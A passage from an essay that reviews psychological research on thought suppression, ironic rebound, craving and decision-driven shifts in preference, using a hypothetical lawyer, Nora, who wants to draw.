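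Clark's co-authors include both Anderson, who helped to invent the task, and Jonathan Fawcett, who took part in Wiechert's failed replication, so the dispute isn't simply between believers and sceptics. A larger test is under way. *Controlling unwanted memories* (2021) describes a replication at many laboratories using a plan registered in advance, and APS's *Forgetting By Design* (2026), the programme of a psychology symposium held in Barcelona in May, lists a talk on it. The programme describes suppression as observable but dependent on context.

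In *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up Later Recall*, Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026) found that practice at recalling a word made later recall faster, but blocking a word didn't make it slower. This is slightly at odds with the view that blocking gradually weakens a memory, since one might expect a weakened memory to take longer to recall. Overall, the evidence most likely means that blocking causes some forgetting, but not reliably enough to be detected in every experiment.

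Suppression also seems to work worst for the people with most reason to want it. Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders*, pooled 25 studies and found an effect of 0.28 for healthy people, though they warn that unpublished failures may have inflated this figure. The effect was close to zero for depressed people and slightly reversed for anxious people. In the 2015 study *Failing to Forget*, a comparison group showed 10.8 percent forgetting for the gist of what they had blocked, compared with 1.7 percent for people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Poor suppression might let intrusive memories persist, or the disorder might make suppression harder, and studies of this design can't show which is true.

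Stramaccia and colleagues found the largest effect, 0.42, in people with a repressive coping style. So at least some people who report little distress may be unusually good at keeping things out of mind, as well as keen to make a good impression.

### Training people to block their fears

Therapists have often warned patients against suppressing thoughts. Much of the recent evidence for this warning comes from experiments in which people try not to think of a white bear, so the instructions themselves mention the forbidden thought. *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (Mamat and Anderson, 2023) tested the warning directly during the Covid-19 pandemic.

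Mamat and Anderson recruited 120 adults from 16 countries, with an average age of 27, and had each of them list fears, hopes and neutral events that might happen in the next two years. Participants gave a reminder word and a key detail for each event. The researchers then randomly assigned 61 people to block fears and 59 to block neutral events. Over three days of training by video call, participants saw a reminder for four seconds, and had to recognise the event it stood for and then stop any thought or image of it. They did this 36 times for each event. Other events from their lists, which they neither blocked nor imagined, served as a baseline.

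Right after training, people recalled fewer details of the blocked events than of the baseline ones, and found them less vivid and less upsetting. Hardly anyone got worse. Of the 61 people who had blocked fears, six found those fears more vivid than before, but five also found fears they hadn't blocked more vivid. Those who had blocked fears also improved more in overall mental health than those who had blocked neutral events, although the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

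The results after three months were more mixed. People remembered the blocked events as well as the baseline ones, so the forgetting had worn off. Both kinds of event were still less vivid than before the training, and there was no sign of a rebound. People who had blocked fears were still less depressed than at the start, but the two groups no longer differed on the overall measure of mental health. The more anxious participants had kept more of their gains. So had the people with probable PTSD in the fear-blocking group, but there were only 11 of them, which is a very small number to rely on.

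This is good evidence that a short course of blocking feared thoughts does little harm, but weaker evidence that it has lasting benefits. Four out of five participants said they had kept using the technique, and those who used it more had improved more. But that might be because people who were getting better found it easier to use. Every participant got some kind of suppression training, so we can't tell how much they would have recovered without it.

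Mamat and Anderson's participants also had to face each reminder and acknowledge the fear before stopping the thought. Nora gets no such practice when she avoids reminders by taking the street without an art shop, so their results can't be used to recommend her detour.

### From memories to drives

Unlike a word pair, the wish to draw can return without a reminder. Nora may forget what the studio looks like and still be restless at her desk on a Thursday. Hunger is the extreme case, since nobody stops being hungry by forgetting a meal. According to Bibliomania's summary, Freud thought that repression doesn't occur when an unmet need such as hunger becomes unbearable. The wish to draw is presumably somewhere between hunger and "maple", but think/no-think experiments can't show where, because they measure what people recall and not what they want.

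Fears are closer to drives, since a fear moves people to avoid something or prepare for it. The participants' lower anxiety suggests that blocking can weaken a motive for a while. Verma and Anderson (2026) have also begun to study people who deliberately blunt the emotion a memory arouses, and report in *Feel Less, Remember Less* that this too leads to forgetting. But Mamat and Anderson measured memory and mood, not what people did about the events they feared. Someone who had blocked her fear of failing an exam might have felt better and studied less. Most people would be glad to lose a fear, but Nora might not be glad to lose her wish to draw, which she has had since she was nine.

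Blocking a thought can also prevent a person from finding out that it is mistaken. Niczyporuk gives this as a reason why therapists often have patients confront painful thoughts, but thinks suppression can be useful, depending on the person and the situation. In one version of Nora's story, her wish to draw rested on a false belief about her grandfather. If she had been blocking every thought of drawing that week, she would probably have left his letters in their box.

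## Thought suppression and ironic rebound

Blocking a thought may also backfire, as when people try to put a worry out of their minds at bedtime and then can think of little else. The young Dostoevsky supposedly challenged his brother not to think of a white bear. In 1987 the American psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues turned that challenge into an experiment. Their result seems to contradict the think/no-think experiments, in which people who blocked a word later found it slightly harder to recall.

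### The white bear experiment

Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987), in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, recruited 34 students at Trinity University in Texas. Each student sat alone with a tape recorder and practised saying aloud whatever came to mind. The student then spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear and another five trying to think of one. The researchers randomly assigned half the students to suppress the thought first.

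In both periods the students rang a bell whenever they said "white bear" or one came to mind. The researchers counted the rings and the mentions on the tapes, treating a ring and a mention at the same moment as one thought. These are the average numbers of thoughts in five minutes:

| Order of tasks | While trying not to think of the bear | While trying to think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
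| Thought of the bear first | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Students thought of the bear more than once a minute while trying not to. But the experiment became famous for the results in the right-hand column. Once free to think of the bear, students who had just been suppressing the thought had it about a third more often than students who began the experiment free to think of it. They also rang the bell more often as the five minutes went on, whereas the ringing tailed off in every other period.

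A second experiment, with usable recordings from 49 students, found the same thing and added another group. These students also suppressed first, but were told to think of a red Volkswagen if a white bear came to mind. The instruction did little to reduce thoughts of the bear during suppression, but afterwards this group thought of the bear 21 times on average, compared with 34 for students who had suppressed it without that instruction and 15 for students who had begun by thinking of it.

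The students who suppressed without the car as a distraction had also reported the most thoughts of bears during suppression, so they may just have been more inclined to ring the bell. The time students spent talking about bears showed a similar pattern, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

### Why a suppressed thought might come back

Wegner and colleagues first explained the rebound by the way people distract themselves. A student who is trying not to think of a white bear thinks about something else, such as the light switch, then gets bored and moves on to the door and the carpet. Each time, she in effect notes that the thing is not a white bear, which weakly links it to white bears, so the room fills with reminders. Someone who thinks only of a Volkswagen creates one reminder instead of dozens. If this is right, the rebound should be weaker in a different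 room, and tax files might start to remind Nora of drawing if she reads them to take her mind off it.

Wegner's *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994) offered a broader theory, which also covers failures that happen while someone is still trying to suppress a thought. It goes roughly like this:

1. The person searches for other things to think about. Wegner calls this the operating process. It is conscious and takes effort.
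2. Meanwhile, a monitoring process checks whether the search is working by looking for signs of the forbidden thought. It takes little effort, and the person isn't aware of it.
3. Looking for the thought makes it come to mind slightly more easily. Usually this does no harm, because the operating process soon supplies a distraction.
4. If the person is tired, rushed or busy with another task, the operating process falters while the monitoring continues. The forbidden thought then comes to mind more easily than if the person had never tried to avoid it.

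Psychologists call the extra demand in the last step cognitive load. The theory implies that Nora would have more thoughts about drawing in a week when she had flu, because she would still be watching for them but would be too ill to distract herself.

In *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought*, Wegner, Erber and Zanakos (1993) asked people who were remembering a happy or sad event to make their mood better or worse. People with nothing else to do succeeded, but those who were also rehearsing a nine-digit number ended up in the opposite mood to the one they wanted.

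Movements can go wrong in the same way. Wegner (2009), in *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing*, describes people who hold a weight on a string and try to stop it swinging in one direction. It often swings in that direction, and more so if they are counting backwards from 1,000 by threes. But he concedes that ironic effects are often small and that experimenters often need a deadline or a distracting task to produce them. He thinks people succeed in controlling their thoughts far more often than they fail.

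### How large the effects are

Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001), in *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, pooled controlled studies and found a small to moderate rebound. Its size depended on what people were suppressing and how researchers measured the rebound. People with a clinical diagnosis did not show a larger rebound than people without one. This weakens the case for theories that use rebound to explain obsessions and other disorders, although few of the studies included patients.

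Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, analysed 31 studies and separated the effects during suppression from those afterwards. The next table gives the differences in standard deviations. A positive number means that the thought occurred more often, or came to mind more easily, in people who suppressed it than in people who concentrated on it.

| When the researchers measured the thought | Comparisons | Average difference |
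|---|---|---|
| During suppression, without cognitive load | 35 | −1.38 |
| During suppression, with cognitive load | 7 | +0.34 |
| After suppression | 41 | +0.19 |

Thought suppression works while people can give it their attention, and seems to backfire when they can't, as Wegner predicted. After they stop suppressing a thought, it rebounds slightly.

The rebound may not be real. Small studies that find no effect often go unpublished, so the published ones make the rebound look stronger than it is. When Wang and colleagues corrected for this, the rebound fell to −0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They warn that the correction is unreliable when results vary as much as these do. But Niczyporuk points out that in 46 percent of the comparisons in their analysis, suppressors had the thought *less* afterwards.

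The result for cognitive load is also less secure than it looks. Few of the experimenters compared people with and without a load, so the analysis mostly compares one set of studies with another. The studies with a load also tended to measure thoughts indirectly, for instance by how much a forbidden word slowed people down when they had to name the colour of its letters. The one load study that asked people to count their own thoughts found no ironic effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may under-report forbidden thoughts to look obedient, which would make the direct counts too low. The indirect tests may instead measure something other than how often a person has the thought.

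Niczyporuk concluded in December 2025 that nobody has convincingly demonstrated the paradoxical effects. This seems right about the rebound. The effect of load has somewhat better support, but from only seven comparisons involving 355 people. Some teaching material is much more confident. The university textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation* states that suppressing a thought will "inevitably" increase it later.

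Nearly all of this evidence covers only a few minutes, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody knows how long a rebound lasts beyond the first ten. One exception in their analysis is a 1994 experiment by Trinder and Salkovskis, in which 32 people dealt with their own intrusive thoughts over four days. Those who tried to suppress the thoughts had more of them during suppression, by 1.67 standard deviations. This is the largest ironic effect during suppression in the analysis, and it appeared without any added load. One small study is weak evidence, but this one is closer to everyday life than five-minute sessions with a tape recorder.

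But Wegner speculated that searching for distractions might become automatic with practice. If he was right, Nora could find it easier to take her detour round the art shop in the second year than in the first.

### The comparison group

In the white bear experiment, the students who hadn't yet suppressed the bear were trying to think about it, so no group was simply left alone. Wang and colleagues included only experiments with this kind of comparison group because they were testing Wegner's theory, which is about how attempts at mental control fail. Someone who lets her mind wander isn't attempting mental control, so she can't fail in that way. The comparison makes sense as a test of the theory, but it is a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to suppress a thought. Nora's alternative to suppressing thoughts of drawing is to let them come and go rather than concentrate on them for five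 minutes.

The comparison group affects what each average means. The large negative figure mainly shows that, as expected, people who try not to think of something think of it less than people who try to think of it. The positive figure under load is harder to interpret. A load interferes with concentrating as well as with suppressing, so part of the gap comes from people who were told to think of the bear but kept losing track of it. The suppressors could have more bear thoughts than these people but no more than if they had tried to do neither.

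The rebound has a similar problem. Researchers look for it while both groups are trying to think of the target, so the experiments measure how readily people can produce a thought on request, and nobody at the firm asks Nora to think about drawing.

The original experiment has a further difficulty, because it compared one group's second period (22.1 thoughts) with the other group's first (16.4). Fatigue probably doesn't explain the difference, since it should have reduced the later count. But the students who suppressed first had more time to get used to talking to a tape recorder, which might have increased their count.

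Think/no-think experiments have a better baseline. The training in which people blocked their fears did too, and it produced no rebound. Mamat and Anderson also checked whether very intense fears were an exception, and found that the more intense a fear was initially, the more its vividness tended to fall.

### From white bears to cigarettes and chocolate

Wegner and his colleagues chose a subject that few people have strong feelings about. To learn about drives, we need experiments that measure what people do after suppressing thoughts of something they want.

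For their 2010 paper *I suppress, therefore I smoke*, Erskine, Georgiou and Kvavilashvili had smokers record how many cigarettes they smoked over three weeks. During the second week, one group tried not to think about smoking, another deliberately thought about it, and a third only kept the record. The group that tried not to think about smoking smoked less than the other two that week, but more than them the week after.

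This experiment is better evidence about drives than the white bear studies. It measured behaviour, lasted for weeks, and included people who were neither suppressing nor concentrating. The result fits the idea that people can hold back a drive for a while, but that it survives and then rebounds. However, this is one experiment, and it relied on smokers' own records. Nicotine also creates a physical dependence that drawing does not, so smokers who go back to cigarettes may be responding to withdrawal as well as to their earlier suppression.

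In an earlier experiment by Erskine, women who had suppressed thoughts of chocolate ate more of it in a later taste test than women who had talked about it, but among men the talkers ate more. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the suppressors showed no rebound in thoughts of chocolate (a difference of −0.12). So the amount people eat after suppression may not depend on how often they think about the food, and counting thoughts could miss changes in the drive.

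Forbidding people something may also make them want it more, whether or not they try to suppress the thought of it. Psychologists call the urge to take back a restricted freedom reactance. *Taming the white bear* (2023) describes earlier research in which people wanted a food more after an experimenter forbade it. The effect disappeared when the experimenter asked them to avoid the food but told them to "feel free" to eat it if they needed to. Nora's firm expects her at her desk until eight, so part of her longing for Thursday evenings could be resentment of the firm. If a partner told her she could leave whenever she liked, she might want to draw less.

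Secrecy can have a similar effect on attraction. Wegner describes an experiment in which pairs of strangers played footsie under a table. Those who had to hide it from the others at the table were more attracted to their partners afterwards. The researchers had paired them at random, so the secrecy seems to have created some of the attraction rather than just uncovering an existing desire.

Surveys of smokers and dieters are harder to interpret, because people with stronger cravings have more to suppress. Psychologists usually measure the habit of suppressing thoughts with the White Bear Suppression Inventory, a questionnaire. People who score highly on it tend to have more psychological problems. But some of its questions are about having unwanted thoughts rather than trying to suppress them. Niczyporuk reports that when Nosen and Woody adapted it for smokers and separated the two kinds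 of question, cravings correlated with having the thoughts but not with suppressing them. Smokers who had tried and failed to quit also had more unwanted thoughts than those who had succeeded, but the two groups did not differ in how much they suppressed their thoughts.

Research on eating has the same problem with cause and effect. *Dieting and Disinhibited Eating Patterns in Adult Women with Normal Body Weight* (2021) found that women who were more concerned about dieting reported more uncontrolled and emotional eating. Dieting might cause the lapses, or women who often lose control might diet to compensate. *The Cognitive Control of Eating and Body Weight* (2019) argues nearly the opposite of the rebound theory, that people overeat because they fail to inhibit thoughts and memories of tasty food, so better suppression would help them. A 2025 brain-recording experiment, *Decreased Memory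 Suppression Ability in Restrained Eaters on Food Information*, fits this view. It found that people who restrict their eating are worse at suppressing memories of food. But years of restriction might have made them worse at it, and an experiment that only compares two groups can't rule that out.

### Accepting a craving

Some therapists teach people to accept a craving, which means noticing it without acting on it or trying to suppress it. Wegner's theory gives a reason to expect this to help, because someone who isn't trying to keep a thought out has no need to monitor for it. In 2009 he called acceptance promising but said such therapies remained largely untested.

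Forman and colleagues tried something close to a direct comparison in 2007. They asked 98 students to carry transparent boxes of chocolates for two days without eating any. Some students learned to accept their cravings, others learned to control them by distracting themselves and challenging their thoughts about food, and the rest got no advice. Acceptance worked best for the students who were most easily tempted by food around them. But those who were least easily tempted had stronger cravings if they had learned acceptance, perhaps because it made them pay attention to chocolates they would otherwise have ignored.

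The result gives no general reason to prefer acceptance. The control lessons included more than suppression, so we can't tell from the experiment whether suppression itself was the problem. Two days with a box of chocolates is also a milder test than giving up smoking.

Even when acceptance works, it does not reconcile the craving with the person's other drives. A smoker who accepts her craving still leaves it unsatisfied, and she has learned nothing that would remove it. She only stops trying to keep it out of her thoughts. This is close to the position open to Frankfurt, in which a person admits that a desire is her own but doesn't let it decide what she does. Every Thursday for years, Nora could likewise accept her wish to draw and never pick up a pencil.

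### What a returning thought is evidence of

A suppressed thought can return without a drive behind it, so its return is weak evidence of one. The students in the white bear study had no suppressed longing for bears, yet bears kept coming to mind. Dreams are no better as evidence. Wegner reports that people who suppress a topic before going to sleep dream about it more often, whether the topic is neutral or emotional. So if Nora dreamed about a life-drawing class, it might only mean that she had been trying not to think about it.

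This weakens one of the tests for suppression, whether the drive returns under stress. If Wegner is right about load, any thought a person is monitoring for should come up more when she is ill or overworked, however little she cares about it. Thoughts of drawing during a bad week would suggest that Nora was still trying to keep them out, but they would be much weaker evidence of how strongly she wanted to draw.

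Niczyporuk credits Förster and Liberman with another explanation of the rebound, in which people notice that a thought keeps breaking through and infer that they must want to think about it. They then think about it more once they are allowed to. Nora herself could make this inference and mistakenly decide that she must be an artist at heart, partly because the thought of drawing has been so hard to get rid of.

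A drive can survive even when the thought of it has stopped coming back. Healthy people can often keep a thought out for a while, and the smokers smoked less during the week in which they suppressed thoughts of smoking, though their drive to smoke had plainly survived. Other drives may fade if they go unsatisfied for long enough, as Nietzsche expected, but experiments that last five minutes or even three weeks can't show how often that happens.

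As with the offer of a paid year off, seeing what Nora does with free time after she stops suppressing the thought would be more informative. If she draws, the wish probably survived, whatever happened to her thoughts in the meantime.

Until then, suppression takes up some of her attention. Niczyporuk notes that fatigue and lack of sleep also make people worse at blocking memories in think/no-think experiments, and suggests that prolonged suppression may wear down the ability to control thoughts in general. Nobody has properly tested this, but it is one reason to think that short periods of suppression are safer than long ones. Some treatments for chronic worry deliberately use short periods. The patient sets aside a time and place for worrying, and when a worry comes up during the rest of the day, she interrupts it and puts it off until then.

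## How deciding makes the losing side seem less valuable

Someone who no longer values a wish much doesn't need to keep it out of mind. In one version of Nora's story, drawing now seems a bit childish to her, and she can walk past the art shop because nothing in the window tempts her. She thought hard about whether to keep putting the firm first, and by the time she decided, drawing seemed less valuable than it had a week earlier. Nobody had forbidden the wish, and she hadn't set out to think less of it.

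Experimenters have seen much the same thing in people choosing between verdicts, jobs and snacks. They disagree about how much of the effect comes from how they measure it and whether people who change their opinions like this are making a mistake.

### A network of considerations

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, tested a model in which a person's considerations affect the conclusion, as we usually suppose, but the conclusion also affects the considerations. The model is a network in which each consideration and each possible conclusion is a node, with a score for how far the person accepts it. Nodes that fit together raise each other's scores, nodes that conflict lower them, and the scores keep changing until they settle. The resulting movement of a person's opinions towards whichever conclusion is winning is called a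 coherence shift.

Suppose Nora is considering the conclusion "stay at my desk until eight", which fits with "making partner matters" and conflicts with "drawing matters". Each of these three nodes has a score from −1 (completely rejected) to +1 (completely accepted). The conclusion starts at 0, partnership at 0.4 and drawing at 0.3, so Nora begins by valuing both partnership and drawing. In each round, a node's new score is its old score, plus half the score of any node it fits with, minus half the score of any node it conflicts with. All three scores change at once, and none can go beyond −1 or +1.

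In the first round, the conclusion rises to 0 + 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. In the second, that score raises the partnership consideration by 0.025 and lowers the drawing consideration by 0.025. The wider gap between them makes the conclusion rise faster.

| Round | Stay until eight | Making partner matters | Drawing matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
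| 6 | 0.88 | 0.97 | −0.27 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Nora ends up certain that she should stay and convinced that drawing doesn't matter, although she has learned nothing about drawing. If the two considerations had swapped starting scores, she would have ended up leaving early and thinking that partnership didn't matter.

The outcome also depends on how many other considerations support each one. Suppose we add a fourth node, "I want to be good at something besides tax", which starts at 0.3 and fits with drawing. The network then rejects staying until eight, even though partnership still starts higher than drawing. So in this model, a minority value could lose because few other considerations support it, and losing could then make it seem worthless.

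This toy network exaggerates the effect. In Holyoak and Simon's simulation, which had twelve arguments and two verdicts, scores decayed a little each round and earlier beliefs continued to influence them. The simulated person still went from weak, mixed opinions to a firm verdict, accepting every argument on one side and rejecting every argument on the other. A slightly stronger initial opinion on one of the twelve arguments determined which side won.

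### A libel case

To see whether people behave like this, Holyoak and Simon asked students in Los Angeles to judge a fictional lawsuit. An investor, Jack Smith, had posted a gloomy message about a software company, Quest, on an electronic bulletin board. Quest's share price fell, the company went bankrupt, and it sued Smith for libel. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was true, whether Smith had acted out of spite, and whether the Internet was more like a newspaper, which libel law covered, or a telephone system, which it didn't.

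Before they heard about the case, the students rated the same points as separate questions about other people and companies. On a scale from −5 to +5, where positive numbers favour Quest, the 26 students who would later decide for Quest averaged 0.37 and the 22 who would decide for Smith averaged −0.20. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, so the gap between the groups had grown from about half a point to three points. Three-quarters of the students rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, even though they had split almost evenly on the verdict.

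Half of these students also rated the points partway through, after being told to hold off until another judge had ruled on a related case. Their opinions had already shifted, which suggests that the shift helps people reach a decision and isn't only a way of justifying one afterwards. But the students had just said which way they were leaning, and some may have privately made up their minds.

In another experiment, some students read that Smith had a history of unscrupulous dealing, and others read that he had been an honest critic of companies. Of those who read the bad history, 78 percent decided for Quest, compared with 28 percent of the others. Those who read the bad history were also more inclined to believe that Smith's message was false and had caused the collapse. Some of this difference may be sensible, since a dishonest man's claims deserve less trust, but statistical models in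 which his history directly affected students' judgment of each argument fitted the results worse than the coherence model.

About half an hour after giving their first ratings, the students in the same experiment tried to reproduce them from memory. Those who had decided for Quest remembered an average rating of 0.16, when it had been −0.10. Those who had decided for Smith remembered −0.81, when it had been −0.34. The students' current opinions predicted what they remembered slightly better than their actual first ratings did. An earlier experiment with 19 students and a longer delay found a similar bias among those who had decided for Smith, though the result was not quite statistically significant. If Nora's memory works the same way, she may sincerely say that drawing never meant that much to her.

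### Job offers

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, gave 80 students a choice closer to Nora's. One job had a short commute and a private office, while the other had better pay and more holiday. One was in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. Most students chose the job in the better location. They also came to think more highly of its other features and less highly of the other job's, even though a better location is no reason to care more about things like a private office.

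A second experiment left out the location and dealt with the problem of private decisions. The researchers told another 80 students to wait because one employer might be bought out, and had them rate the features before asking which way they leaned. Students who went on to choose the better-paid job favoured its features by 0.07 at the start, on a scale from −1 to +1. This rose to 0.22 while they waited and 0.27 after they chose. Among those who chose the other job, the figure went from 0.06 to 0.07 to 0.11, so their ratings hardly changed before they decided.

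These shifts were smaller than in the libel case. The researchers suggest this is because features such as salary leave less room for reinterpretation. Hardly anyone would come to prefer lower pay, but a reasonable person could favour either the newspaper or the telephone comparison. The value of drawing is also open to interpretation, so Nora's opinion of it might shift more than her opinion of her salary. The job experiments didn't test what the students remembered of their earlier views.

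In a follow-up, *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues found that much of the change soon wears off. A week after choosing, 28 students found the features about as desirable as they had at the start. Another 82 students made two choices each and rated the features again within about 15 minutes. By then the shift persisted in only one of the four groups, those who had chosen the better-paid job. The researchers conclude that these shifts let people make hard decisions without committing them to the altered preferences afterwards.

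One of their results fits this less well. The 28 students also rated how *important* each feature was, from 0 to 8. Their ratings for the features on which their chosen job was worse fell from 5.7 to 4.6 when they decided, and were still only 4.8 a week later. Ratings for the features on which it was better had also fallen by then, to 5.2, so some of the drop may have had nothing to do with the choice. But the students still seemed to value what they had given up a little less.

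The students could also forget about these imaginary jobs once they had chosen. Simon and colleagues note that people revisit some real decisions, and may construct their preferences afresh each time. Nora has to decide again every Thursday, so her low opinion of drawing may not have time to wear off.

### Thinking less of a rejected option

In *Postdecision Changes in Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, and then choose one of two to keep. When they rated the products again, they tended to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less.

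Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives, and usually explain it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that clash. Knowing the rejected radio's good points clashes with having rejected it, so the person feels better if she decides the radio wasn't that good.

Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this experiment would show spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings and rankings are imprecise, so if someone ranks a Monet above a Renoir and then chooses the Renoir, there is a good chance that the ranking was slightly off and she liked the Renoir more all along. When she ranks them again, the Renoir will probably go up, and it will look as though choosing it made her like it more.

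A made-up example shows how the error arises. Suppose everyone ranks one picture two places above another. Three-quarters then choose the higher picture and a quarter choose the lower one, which are typical proportions. Nobody's preferences change, so when they rank the pictures again, the average gap is still two places. But those who chose the higher picture now put it three places ahead, while those who chose the lower one put that picture one place ahead (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2).

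Researchers usually measure spreading by how far the chosen picture has moved relative to the rejected one. For the first group, the chosen picture's lead grew from two places to three, a spread of one. For the second, the chosen picture went from two places behind to one ahead, a spread of three. The average spread is 1.5 places, and choosing caused none of it.

Chen and Risen find a similar error in Egan, Santos and Bloom's experiment with four-year-olds. The children seemed to like three things equally, chose the first over the second, and then chose between the second and the third. They picked the second only 37 percent of the time, which looked like evidence that rejecting it had made it less attractive. But suppose a child had slight preferences from the start. Only three rankings put the first thing above the second, and in two of those the third is also above the second. We should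 expect the child to pick the second about a third of the time, even if rejecting it had no effect.

To test their argument, Chen and Risen had one group of students rank art prints, choose between two of them and then rank all the prints again. Another group ranked the prints twice before choosing. The second group showed spreading too, though their choice came too late to have caused it.

Their mathematical proof wrongly assumes that the average gap stays the same. If one picture came out ahead partly by luck, the gap will tend to shrink on a second ranking. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, though it holds in a narrower case. The practical worry remains, because simulations still produce false spreading when the two options start close together, and experimenters usually choose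 pairs like that.

Later experiments avoided the problem. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), people rated holiday destinations before and after a blind choice, which their existing preferences couldn't have guided. Their ratings still changed, but not when a computer made the choice for them.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants. They estimated the effect at 0.40 standard deviations, with a margin of roughly 0.1 either way, and found no sign that unpublished failures had inflated it. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reported a large preregistered experiment that found no effect of merely choosing on decisions about risk. People may have less room to reinterpret a gamble than a holiday or a hobby. So choosing probably makes people think somewhat less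 of what they reject, but not in every kind of decision.

### Rivals that no longer come to mind

A drive can also lose influence because the person seldom thinks of it. Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski (2002), in *Forgetting All Else*, reported six studies of goal shielding, in which reminding people of a goal they were committed to made their other goals harder to bring to mind. The effect was stronger in people who were more committed to the main goal, and for rival goals that served the same broader purpose. It was weaker for goals that helped people achieve the main goal.

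If this applies to Nora, how much her commitment to law blocks thoughts of drawing depends on why she wants to draw. If she wants both law and drawing because she wants to be good at something difficult, that commitment should block thoughts of drawing more than thoughts of visiting her niece. But if she believes that drawing makes her a better lawyer, it should block thoughts of drawing less.

Goal shielding is closer to suppression than to devaluation, because the wish may be as strong as ever but not come to mind. Nora doesn't have to intend to shield her goal, unlike the students who deliberately tried not to think of a white bear. Shah and colleagues found that shielding helps people pursue and achieve their goals, so it isn't a malfunction. But they measured which goals came to mind over short periods, so their studies can't show whether a wish grows weaker when it is kept out of mind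 for years.

Shielding could also make the losing side seem less valuable. When Nora plans her month, she can only weigh what comes to mind. If drawing rarely comes to mind, she may conclude that it can't matter much.

### Learning or distortion

Nora might be right to think less of drawing. People's first opinions are often rough, and a hard choice makes them consider things they had overlooked. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, argue that much of the change comes from this kind of refinement. They had 178 people rate snacks on a 100-point scale, choose between pairs, and rate all the snacks again. Two of the three groups also gave ratings while they were choosing.

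In these two groups, the ratings moved apart by an average of 4.0 and 6.5 points in favour of the snack people were about to choose. Only about two points of this shift remained in the final ratings. Choices tended to be faster and more confident when the shift was larger. People may have exaggerated the difference on the rating scales to make their choice clear, though Lee and Holyoak doubt that this explains the whole shift. They suggest that people magnify the difference between the options while they decide, and that the part that remains afterwards may come from a real improvement in how well they know their own tastes.

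The main evidence offered against distortion is that people's final ratings matched their choices better than their first ratings did. But this would also happen if people adjusted their ratings to fit their choices. The blind choices between holiday destinations are better evidence, because they gave people nothing to learn about the places. At least part of the change in ratings after choosing is therefore distortion.

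Distortion may still help people choose well. Lee and Holyoak describe a 2022 comparison of decision models by Glickman and colleagues, in which giving extra weight to evidence that agreed with the evidence just before it made choices more accurate. But a person can pick the better option and still underrate the other. Even if Nora is right that law matters more to her than drawing, she needs to know how much drawing matters to decide whether to spend one evening a week on it.

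Her change of opinion would count as learning if she had tried a class and found it dull, or realised that she liked the idea of being an artist more than the hours of practice. If only the alternative's appeal had changed, it would count as distortion. She can't tell which happened by checking whether her views now fit together, because a coherence shift would also make them fit. The same worry applies to reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and judgments agree.

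A remaining twinge of regret doesn't settle the question either. *Implicit Ambivalence From Attitude Change* (Petty, Tormala and colleagues, 2006) reports traces of old attitudes in people who had changed their minds. On a test of automatic reactions, they were more neutral than people whose attitudes hadn't changed. They said they were sure of their new opinions, but an indirect measure showed less certainty. They also paid closer attention to further information on the subject. Such traces can presumably remain whether people changed their minds for a good reason or a bad one. The Nora who read her grandfather's letters might still hesitate outside the art shop, even though she was right to drop the belief behind her wish.

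Nora would learn more by reversing the decision, much as she would from the offer of a paid year off. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (2004) reports that people who changed their preferred outcome in a legal case also changed their view of the facts to match. She could try this without waiting for the firm's offer, by spending two weeks as though she had decided to leave at six on Thursdays. If her opinions switched too, she would have a reason not to treat either set as a discovery, though she still wouldn't know which was more accurate.

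Before she starts deliberating, she would do better to write down how much drawing matters to her, why, and what would change her mind, because she may misremember this afterwards. If she later values drawing less, she can check whether any of the things she listed happened. It would also help to reconsider drawing on a quiet Sunday, when she doesn't have to choose between it and work. But her old note isn't necessarily more accurate than her present view. She may have romanticised drawing when she wrote it, and the experiments can't show how much it was really worth.

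## Dialogue between conflicting parts of a person

Velleman expects that if Nora admits her wish to draw, the wish and her ambition will change each other. Many therapists try to bring about this kind of change by having a person speak for each side of a conflict in turn. They report that the two sides often reach some agreement. If that is right, reflection can reconcile conflicting drives, not just let the dominant one suppress the other.

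### Bringing both sides to mind

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, explains how this might work in the LessWrong essay *Integrating disagreeing subagents* (2019). He starts from a theory of consciousness in which many systems in the brain work on the same thing once it becomes conscious. Someone can hold two contradictory beliefs for years if the two never come to mind together. Nobody can check every belief against every other, so people mostly deal with contradictions when they happen to notice them.

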